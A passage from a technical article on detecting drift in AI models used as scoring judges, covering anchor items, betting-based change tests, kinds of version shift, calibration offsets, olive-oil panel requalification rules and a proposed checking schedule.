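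Sunkavalli also kept a separate set of 12 essays as "canaries" and had every judge score them at a temperature of zero at the start of data collection, partway through and at the end. The canaries were meant to reveal whether a model had changed without notice. They instead revealed the withdrawal of Sonnet 4, which any failed call would also have shown. Such withdrawals are a practical risk because a developer can compare two versions only if the old one is still available or its anchor scores are already on file.

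All the judges ran on one hosting service, so these shifts may include changes in how the service ran the models as well as in the models themselves. For a developer who uses the same service, the combined effect is what matters.

### A worse product or a changed judge

Anchor items are also useful when routine scores fall and nobody knows why. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, considers a company that monitors an AI product with a judge. A falling score may mean that the product has become worse or the judge harsher, and a company that guesses wrong may withdraw a sound product or keep a faulty one.

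Li's solution is a set of anchor items with frozen human scores. The current judge scores these items at regular intervals, mixed in with the product's new outputs. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so if routine scores fall while the anchor scores hold steady, the product is the likely cause. If the anchor scores move, the judge has changed. The judge's own earlier scores would be enough to establish that, but the human scores also show whether the judge has moved toward or away from people's judgments.

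To be able to check after every anchor score without piling up false alarms, Li uses a test that works like a series of fair bets. The program starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the next gap between the judge's score and the human score will be smaller than the baseline average. When the score arrives, the program multiplies the stake by

e = 1 + λ · (q − g)

Here q is the baseline gap and g the new one, both rescaled to 0–1, and λ is the size of the bet, which the program sets using only earlier results. The program also bets a second stake in the other direction. Suppose q is .50 and λ is 1. A gap of .40 multiplies the first stake by 1.1, and a gap of .60 multiplies it by 0.9. If the judge is unchanged, the stake does not grow on average. If the judge has become harsher and the gap is .40 every time, the stake passes 100 after 49 anchor scores.

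A 1939 result by the mathematician Jean Ville makes this a test. The chance that a fair stake starting at 1 ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, no matter how long the betting goes on or how often anyone checks. Li's monitor for chatbot answers had ten stakes, two directions for each of five attributes, and signaled when any of them reached 100, so its total false-alarm rate was at most 10%.

Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 items in which the judge, the product, both or neither changed after item 300. The judge scored one of 200 anchor items for every five places in the stream. One test replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most scores by no more than .07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries of online posts. Detection took about 500 items, or 100 anchor scores. The monitor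 never wrongly flagged the product, partly because the product alarm responds only to falling scores and the new judge tended to give higher ones.

A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test, because it also lowered the routine scores and could set off the product alarm first. Li's program therefore waits for up to 300 more items before attributing the drop to the product, in case the anchor alarm follows. It correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 runs on summaries, where the new prompt lowered scores more. In half of these runs the product had also become worse. Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict there, reasoning that a changed judge's scores are not evidence about the product. A team that gets this verdict still doesn't know whether its product is sound.

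The method fails if anchor scores arrive too slowly. In 60 runs where only the judge had changed, the program wrongly attributed the change to the product 48 times. These runs used 50 anchors, one anchor call for every 20 items, and a shorter wait of 50 items.

Li compared the betting test with what the paper calls the industry default, an ordinary significance test on the most recent scores, rerun after each new score. When nothing had changed, the significance test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of chatbot answers, and the betting test did so in 3%. A Page–Hinkley detector, a close relative of the CUSUM, had few false alarms but caught the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash only 8% of the time on the chatbot answers.

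This is a reason to be cautious about CUSUM methods, but not a strong argument against the weekly chart. Li's detector received one anchor score at a time and had to cover ten comparisons at once, while the weekly chart averages 20 paired differences. Li's test could probably be made more sensitive too. It compares each anchor's gap with the average for all anchors, so differences between the anchors add noise. Comparing each anchor with its own baseline would remove most of that noise.

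### Origin, order and resolution

A change in the average is only one of the ways in which a new version can differ from the old one. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three kinds of change, using a simple model of how a judge arrives at a score:

score = g(w · z + b)

In this model, z stands for the judge's assessments of an item on several criteria, w for the weight of each criterion, b for a constant, and g for a rising curve that converts the total into a score.

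- A change of **origin** is a change in b. The scores move up or down but the items keep their order.
- A change of **order** is a change in w. Suppose one story has an 8 for imagery and a 4 for plot, and another has the reverse. A judge that weights the two equally gives both stories a 6. If a new version puts three quarters of the weight on imagery, they get a 7 and a 5. No formula applied to the old scores could predict this, because the old scores were identical.
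- A change of **resolution** is a flattening of g, so that items of different quality get nearly the same score.

In panel-testing terms, these correspond roughly to a change in severity, a disagreement between the old and new judges, and a loss of discrimination.

Zhang and Yang tested three replacements of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They froze both versions of each model, so unlike Sunkavalli they could rule out changes by a provider. They used 348 research proposals derived from papers submitted to machine-learning conferences between 2022 and 2026, with reviewers' ratings of their soundness. Forty-eight proposals served as anchors (12 clean, 12 with known flaws and 24 ordinary), and the other 300 formed a wider pool. The shifts below are in standard deviations of the scores.

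| Replacement | Shift on anchors | Shift on wider pool | Rank agreement between versions (Kendall's tau) | Pairs tied under new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | .31 more lenient | .33 more lenient | .61 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | .30 stricter | .11 stricter | .51 | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | .65 more lenient | .45 more lenient | .18 | 86% |

Zhang and Yang tested the common belief that newer judges are harsher, and the Qwen result alone refutes it as a general rule.

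They class the Qwen update as mainly a change of origin. Of the proposals in the top 30%, 37% changed between versions, but 24% to 29% changed when either version scored the same pool a second time. Most of the turnover was therefore replicate error, which a developer who scored everything once would have blamed on the update.

The new version of Gemma ranked the proposals in a different order from the old one. It was .80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest and .43 more lenient on the highest-rated third. A judge that merely used more of the scale could produce the same pattern. However, a straight-line conversion of old scores into new ones removed less than 8% of the spread in the individual shifts, even though most of that spread was repeatable, which is better evidence of reordering. Rank agreement between the versions was also lower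 than both versions' agreement with themselves (.70 and .82).

This change was probably an improvement. The gap between clean and flawed anchors grew from 1.00 to 3.92 standard deviations, and the new Gemma's scores followed the reviewers' soundness ratings more closely than the other five judges' scores did. However, replacing a judge with a better one can still make old and new scores impossible to compare.

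The new version of Mistral mostly stopped distinguishing between items. It gave 93% of the pool the same score, which makes it a real counterpart of judge C. A developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that the new judge was somewhat more lenient and might have corrected for that, even though the scores hardly varied anymore.

The new Mistral evidently still distinguished between the proposals. Its written reasons were specific to each one, and when given a different prompt to list defects, it listed more for the flawed anchors than for the clean ones. Rewording the scoring prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores, but changing the temperature did not. The same version used the scale normally on 48 pieces of code. The collapse was therefore specific to this combination of model, prompt and type of item.

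The versions might also have differed because the newer ones had more information about the research. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap between versions by only .06 standard deviations, and a list of general facts not about the proposal narrowed it at least as much. Better information in the prompt is unlikely to make a new version score like the old one, though facts chosen by experts might help more than these machine-written lists.

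### A check before switching versions

Zhang and Yang use these results to derive a test that takes about 200 calls on anchor items. The order of its questions matters because the later ones are meaningless if the judge has collapsed.

1. Has resolution collapsed? It has if more than half the scores share one value, or if clean and flawed items differ by less than .30 standard deviations.
2. Has the order changed? It has if the two versions agree with each other less well than either agrees with itself on a second run.
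3. Has the origin moved? It has if more than 10% of the items end up on the other side of the pass mark.

Depending on the answers, the remedy is to reject the new judge, rescore the old items or recalibrate. Zhang and Yang chose the limits by convention after seeing much of their data, so they tried them on two new pairs of judges. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by .45 standard deviations, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro was more lenient than its V4 Flash by .42. In both cases the test found a healthy judge that needed recalibration. This is encouraging, but neither pair had collapsed, so the most important alarm has only worked on the Mistral case, which it was partly designed to catch.

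In the same study, 16 to 24 anchors led to the same diagnosis as all 48 at least 94% of the time for Qwen and Gemma. The anchors have to be chosen to include both good and bad items, because when the researchers drew eight at random, 62% of the draws could not be used to check whether the judge still distinguished clean items from flawed ones. For Mistral, the gap in scores between clean and flawed items showed the problem in only about half of the resampled sets, while the share of scores on the most common value made it clear.

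### When the anchors mislead

An anchor set shows how the judge's scores have changed on the anchors, but its scores on the items it judges in practice may have shifted differently. Gemma's scores shifted by .30 on the anchors but only .11 on the wider pool, so a developer who used the anchor figure to correct all the scores would have overcorrected. The two margins of error overlap, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

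The GPT pair is a clearer case, and its error went the other way. The anchors shifted by .45 and the pool by .73, with margins that do not overlap. Only 12.5% of the anchors crossed the pass mark, compared with 33% of the pool. Part of the discrepancy may come from the units, because Zhang and Yang divided each shift by the standard deviation of its own set, and a set with deliberately good and bad items is likely to be more spread out. Reporting shifts in points avoids this problem.

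The more basic reason is that a version change affects some items more than others. Gemma became stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so its average shift depends on how many of each the set contains. The type of item also matters, since Qwen's shift toward leniency nearly disappeared on computer code. An anchor set should therefore have roughly the same mix as the judge's real work, with some clearly good and bad items added to check whether the judge can tell them apart. The developer should analyze the added items separately so they don't distort the average.

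Even a representative set goes out of date. If users of a writing tool turn from short stories to screenplays, a judge that has not changed may be much harsher on the new material than human readers, and scores on the old anchors will not reveal this. Human standards can also change. For this reason, Li recommends collecting new human scores from time to time. When a developer replaces some of the anchors, the judge should score the old and new sets together at least once, or the chart will show a jump caused only by the change of items.

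None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. Sunkavalli's newest judges were from the Claude 4.6 generation, Li's was Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Zhang and Yang's included GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The sizes of the shifts they found therefore can't be used to predict the size of the next one. A developer would have to run the anchors again after an update anyway, because neither the direction nor the kind of change was predictable from one version to the next.

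## Correcting, retraining or replacing a judge

When a panel or an AI judge fails a check, the right response depends on the fault. Adding a constant to its scores corrects a judge that is consistently too harsh, but not one that has started to rank the items differently. Panel leaders face a similar choice with their assessors, and olive oil laboratories have written rules for it.

### After a poor result from a panel

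When a panel's scores look unreliable, the panel leader first rules out causes unrelated to the assessors, such as a mislabeled cup or an unevenly salted batch. If the samples and procedure were sound, the leader checks which attributes and which assessors the unreliable scores come from. When the whole panel has trouble with one attribute, its definition may be unclear. An assessor who has trouble alone may need practice.

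The scores may not show why an assessor differs from the rest of the panel. In an example from Meier and colleagues, eight people rated a tomato juice from 0 to 5. One gave its attributes mostly 4s and 5s, and another stayed between 0 and 2. Either might have unusual senses or be unsure how to use the scale, so Meier and colleagues recommend checking their senses before training them on the scale. In the European Sensory Network interview, Forde names surgery, medication and boredom as other possible causes, and suggests talking privately with anyone who keeps performing poorly.

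Usually, the assessor practices with reference samples on the attribute they score poorly and is then retested. If that fails, Meier and colleagues would exclude the assessor from certain analyses or change the panel's membership. Partial exclusion makes sense for someone who can't detect a metallic taste but scores sweetness well.

The belief that retraining restores an established panel is based largely on professional experience. Forde says that targeted training corrects the problem "more often than not", but gives no figures. Meier and colleagues describe 21 assessors who took the same triangle test in five sessions over five weeks. The assessors averaged 69% correct, where guessing would give 33%, and Meier and colleagues credit training with a steady improvement. The example had no comparison group, and people who repeat one test may get better only at that test. The feedback trials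 with wine and beer show that training can move scores toward a target, but they mostly involved new panels rather than experienced assessors whose performance had declined. A panel leader therefore shouldn't assume that retraining has worked until the assessor passes a retest.

### Requalifying an olive oil taster

A trained panel scores virgin olive oils from 0 to 10 for fruitiness and for defects such as rancidity, and its median scores help determine whether an oil counts as extra virgin. The International Olive Council's *Guide for the selection, training and quality control* (2024) sets out when a taster has to retrain:

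- A taster who misses the limits in a single session repeats the test, and retrains only after failing again.
- A taster whose cumulative figure over several sessions is outside the limits retrains without a second try.
- A taster who has been away for more than six months takes a check, and retrains only after failing it.

Tasters who need retraining stay out of panel sessions until their results show that they have regained their competence.

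The limits are in the council's *Internal quality control guidelines for sensory analysis laboratories* (2026). A taster scores six to ten oils twice without knowing which ones are duplicates. The panel leader then calculates a precision number and a deviation number:

PN = Σ_i (x_i1 − x_i2)² / n

DN = Σ_i (x_i − M_i)² / n

Here x_i1 and x_i2 are the taster's two scores for oil i, M_i is the panel's median, and n is the number of oils. The deviation number uses only one of the taster's two scores. Both numbers must be 2.0 or less. The council derives this limit from the tasting method's standard deviation of 0.7 points, which it doubles by convention to 1.4 and then squares to get 1.96.

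Giving a taster a second try after one bad session is sensible because the taster may have exceeded the precision limit by chance. For a taster whose repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, this would happen about 15% of the time with a single duplicated oil and about 6% of the time over six oils.

The choice of limit can decide whether a taster passes. In the council's example, a taster scores three oils with known reference values. The taster gives 3.9 for fruitiness against a reference of 4.3, and 2.0 and 8.0 for defects against references of 1.0 and 6.1. All three scores are within two standard deviations of their references, so the taster passes under the rule that uses that limit. The two defect scores are outside the references' confidence limits, so the taster fails under the council's stricter rule. The panel leader may use either rule.

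It is also hard to tell from these numbers which fault a taster has. All four invented judges of vividness would pass the precision check, and judge C, which gave nearly every passage a 7, would have the best figure (0.17). All four would fail the deviation check, with figures from 2.5 for judge A to 9.8 for judge B, partly because the median of only four scores is easily distorted. The deviation figure doesn't show whether a judge is harsh, like B, or ranks passages oddly, like D. The council recommends control charts to show the direction of the differences. A taster is out of control after ten consecutive scores on the same side of the reference, even if each score is within the limits.

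### Matching the remedy to the fault

A developer can begin as a panel leader does, by checking the procedure. This means confirming that the anchor texts are unchanged, that the model, prompt and settings match the record, and that the program is reading the scores correctly. When the new version of Mistral gave nearly every research proposal the same score, Zhang and Yang checked 252 of its responses and found them all readable and of ordinary length, so the fault was in the judge's scoring.

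Once the procedure is in order, the fault determines the remedy:

| Fault | Remedy | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy scores | Average more calls per item | Leaves severity and disagreement unchanged |
| Steady severity | Add an offset calculated from human-scored items | Leaves the order of the items unchanged |
| Compressed scale | Put new scale examples in the prompt, or apply a linear map | New examples make a new judge; a map stretches the noise too |
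| Changed order after an update | Rescore the old items with the new judge, or keep the old judge | The provider may withdraw the old judge |
| Score collapse | Withdraw the judge | A replacement has to qualify from the beginning |

Averaging can't cure severity because every call contains the same error. If a judge's severity is b, its disagreement with the human marks is d and its replicate error is s, the mean squared error of an average of k calls is

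b² + d² + s² / k

Only the last term shrinks as the number of calls, k, grows. In Sunkavalli's Brazilian data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 189 points too harsh, and the average of its three calls had a typical error of 243 points. If its replicate error was close to the overall figure of 43 points, a single call would have had an error of about 246, and averaging an unlimited number of calls would reduce that only to 242. Correcting for the harshness would reduce the three-call error to about 153.

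Adding a constant to the invented judge B's scores brings them into line with judge A's, but this doesn't work for judge D. D scores passage 1 above passage 6, while A scores them the other way round, and any correction that preserves the order of D's scores will leave that disagreement in place. A correction that reorders D's scores could reproduce A's scores for these six passages, but only as a lookup table, so there would be no reason to trust it on a seventh.

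When a judge's scores fall in too narrow a range, giving it scored examples is worth trying before telling it to use the full scale, since that instruction failed in Kim's table experiment. A linear map from the judge's scores to the human scale is enough when the judge already distinguishes the items and the developer only needs the scores converted.

Stretching a collapsed judge's scores can't correct them because they contain no usable differences. A reworded prompt restored part of Mistral's spread, but 65% of the anchors still received its most common score, down from 90%. The same rewording barely affected the old version.

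Replacing one member of a jury also changes the jury's average. If a developer dropped judge B for being harsh, the mean score for the six passages would rise by 0.84 points, even though the passages and the other judges stayed the same. The developer would need to apply an offset to compare scores from before and after the replacement.

### What calibration recovered in essay scoring

Sunkavalli tested several corrections on the Brazilian essays, in a trial that was not part of the plan fixed in advance. Each of 200 rounds used some human-scored essays to set the correction and 400 others to measure the remaining error. These are the averages for the 12 judges:

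| Correction | Human-scored essays used | Typical error, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Offset | 10 | 167 |
| Offset | 30 | 162 |
| Offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear map | 100 | 154 |
| Matching the full distribution of human marks | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays achieved most of the improvement. If the errors that remain after a perfect offset have a standard deviation of s, an offset estimated from n essays leaves a typical error of

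s · √(1 + 1/n)

With s at about 159.5, this gives 167, 162 and 160 for the three sample sizes, as Sunkavalli found. More essays would make the offset more precise but could not bring the error much below 160.

Giving every essay the average human mark would produce an error of about 180 points, the standard deviation of the human marks. On average, the uncorrected judges did worse than that. The linear map did better, but it could not have improved much further because the judges' correlations with the human marks averaged about .51, and at that level even the best straight line leaves an error of about 154 points. Reducing the error further would take a judge that ranks the essays more as the human markers do.

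A best-fitting line also pulls scores toward the middle. At this correlation, the corrected scores would be only about half as spread out as the human marks, so few essays would receive very high or very low scores. Matching the distribution keeps the full spread but enlarges the judge's errors. Sunkavalli attributes the error of 178 to overfitting, but this enlargement would produce an error of about 177 even with unlimited data. The line suits a developer who wants the smallest average error, while one who needs realistic numbers of top and bottom marks may accept the larger error.

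Correction greatly reduced wrong pass-or-fail decisions, but many remained. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 and examined Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheaper judges. Before correction, 56% of all essays passed by the human mark but failed by the judge's, and 1% did the reverse. An offset based on 100 essays cut wrongful fails to 10% but increased wrongful passes to 16%, because it also raised the marks of essays that should have failed. Total errors fell from 57% to 26%. Changing the offset could reduce one kind of error by increasing the other, but reducing both substantially would require a judge that ranks the essays better. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the 12 judges should make such decisions unassisted.

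The human marks for these essays are uncertain, so some of the 26% may be the markers' mistakes. A check on one set of English essays had a firmer reference. If we take one trained rater's scores as correct, the uncorrected judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays, with a median of 66%, while the second trained rater wrongly failed 4%.

An offset also applies only to the task that produced it. When Sunkavalli had judges give the Brazilian essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity changed by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human marks.

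### Old scores after a version change

After an update, a developer may be able to convert old average scores to the new version's scale without rescoring everything. In Sunkavalli's trial, calibrating Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 each on 100 human-scored essays reduced the false 133-point decline between them to 0.1 points on average, although a single calibration could be off by about 13 points in either direction.

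Converting individual scores is harder. Zhang and Yang used 24 anchors to fit straight lines from old scores to new ones. The old version of Gemma had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to estimate a slope well. The fitted slope was 2.5, and applying the line to other proposals widened the average gap between versions from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations. Anchors for a straight-line conversion therefore need to cover most of the range the judge will use.

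Better anchors solved only part of the problem. When Zhang and Yang fitted the line to 80 randomly chosen proposals, it typically removed 81% of the average gap for Qwen but only 25% for Gemma. Even a line fitted to the whole pool of 220 reduced the standard deviation of the individual shifts by less than 8%, from 1.14 to 1.06 points for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma. For Gemma, the unconverted old scores predicted the new ones better than any of five maps did, with an average error of 1.01 points compared with 1.20 to 1.37. Some of the variation in individual shifts is replicate error, which no map could remove.

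The change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was a more favorable case. Zhang and Yang fitted a map on the anchors, as their test had indicated they should, which reduced the share of proposals that passed under one version and failed under the other from 33% to 19%. This would help a developer who accepts everything above a certain score, but not one who accepts the top 30%, because an increasing map doesn't change the ranking.

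Rescoring some of the old items is a reasonable compromise. In a simulation for Qwen, Zhang and Yang chose the top 30% of proposals with a limited number of calls to the new judge. Using mapped old scores for the proposals the new judge had not seen raised the overlap with a full rescoring from 78% to 83%. When the new judge rescored 80 to 150 proposals and a statistical model estimated the other scores, the overlap reached 90% to 94%.

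### Tuning on the monitoring items

The most tempting mistake is to tune a judge on the anchor set and then monitor it with the same anchors. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally accurate wordings of a prompt, and chance moves each one's measured error on the anchors by about 0.2 points. If these chance errors are independent, the wording that scores best will look about 0.37 points better than it really is. The developer will choose it because of this apparent advantage, which will disappear on new items.

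Tuning a judge on the anchors also makes them less useful for detecting drift. A judge fitted to 20 stories may keep scoring those stories correctly while its scores for other stories change. An offset causes a milder version of this problem. It makes the average error zero on the items used to calculate it, so those items can't show whether it works on others.

Zhu and colleagues avoid this by dividing human-scored items into separate groups for proposing combinations of judges, fitting the calibration and choosing the final combination. They also show that trying more candidates takes more items. The error that can arise from choosing among C candidates with n validation items grows roughly in proportion to

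√(log C / n)

Going from 5 candidates to 25 doubles the logarithm, so the developer needs about twice as many validation items for the same protection.

A single developer can manage with three groups of items: one for writing the prompt and choosing its examples, one for fitting an offset or map, and one for the qualifying test and later monitoring. If the judge fails the test and the developer studies the failures to improve the prompt, those items move to the first group, and the next test needs new ones.

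If a judge is simply too severe, correcting its scores with an offset is better than adding an instruction such as "be more lenient" to its prompt. Any edit to the prompt requires a new qualifying test and a new baseline for the control charts, and the instruction could also change how the judge ranks items or uses the scale.

### A checking schedule

This schedule adapts the olive oil rules to AI judges. The last column shows which limits were measured or calculated and which were chosen by convention.

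| When | Check | Limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before first use and after any edit or update | Score 50 held-out items twice | F above its critical value, and replicate error small enough for the decision | The precision from 50 items is calculated; the 5% significance level is convention |
| Same | Find the share of scores on the most common value | No more than half | Convention; it has caught one real collapse |
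| Same | Compare sound items with flawed ones | At least 0.30 standard deviations apart | Convention; it missed the same collapse in about half of resampled anchor sets |
| Same | Compare the judge with human scores | Error no larger than the usual difference between two trained readers | The difference is measured; using it as the limit is convention |
| Before applying a pass mark | Fit an offset on 30 to 100 human-scored items and test it on others | An acceptable rate of wrongful passes and fails | The number of items rests on one essay study; the acceptable rate is the developer's choice |
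| Every batch | Rescore about one item in eleven | Replicate error within its usual range | Convention, from the International Olive Council |
| Every week, and after a long break | Score 20 anchors | Three standard errors on the Shewhart chart, or 5 on the CUSUM | False-alarm rates are calculated; accepting those rates is convention |
| When the model version changes | Score at least 24 anchors twice under each version | Versions agree with each other at least as well as either agrees with itself | Measured on the judges concerned |
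| Same | Count the items that cross the pass mark | No more than 10% | Convention, from Zhang and Yang |
| When the type of item changes, and at least once a year | Collect new human scores | Same as before first use | The need is measured; the yearly interval is convention |

In Zhang and Yang's simulations, any limit from 2% to 12% would have led to the same choices as the 10% limit for all three pairs of open models. But they tested only three pairs, so a developer for whom a wrong decision would have serious consequences should choose a stricter limit.

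A judge that fails a check once should be retested, as a taster would be, because with this many checks, some will fail by chance. After a second failure, the judge should stop scoring until a corrected version passes all the checks required for first use. After a collapse or a known change of version, it should stop scoring without a retest.

Scoring 20 anchors every week would cost between four and five dollars a year at the average price in Sunkavalli's study, about 0.4 cents per call. Human scores account for most of the expense, so developers should save them for the qualifying test and for fitting offsets, and use the judge's own earlier scores to detect drift.
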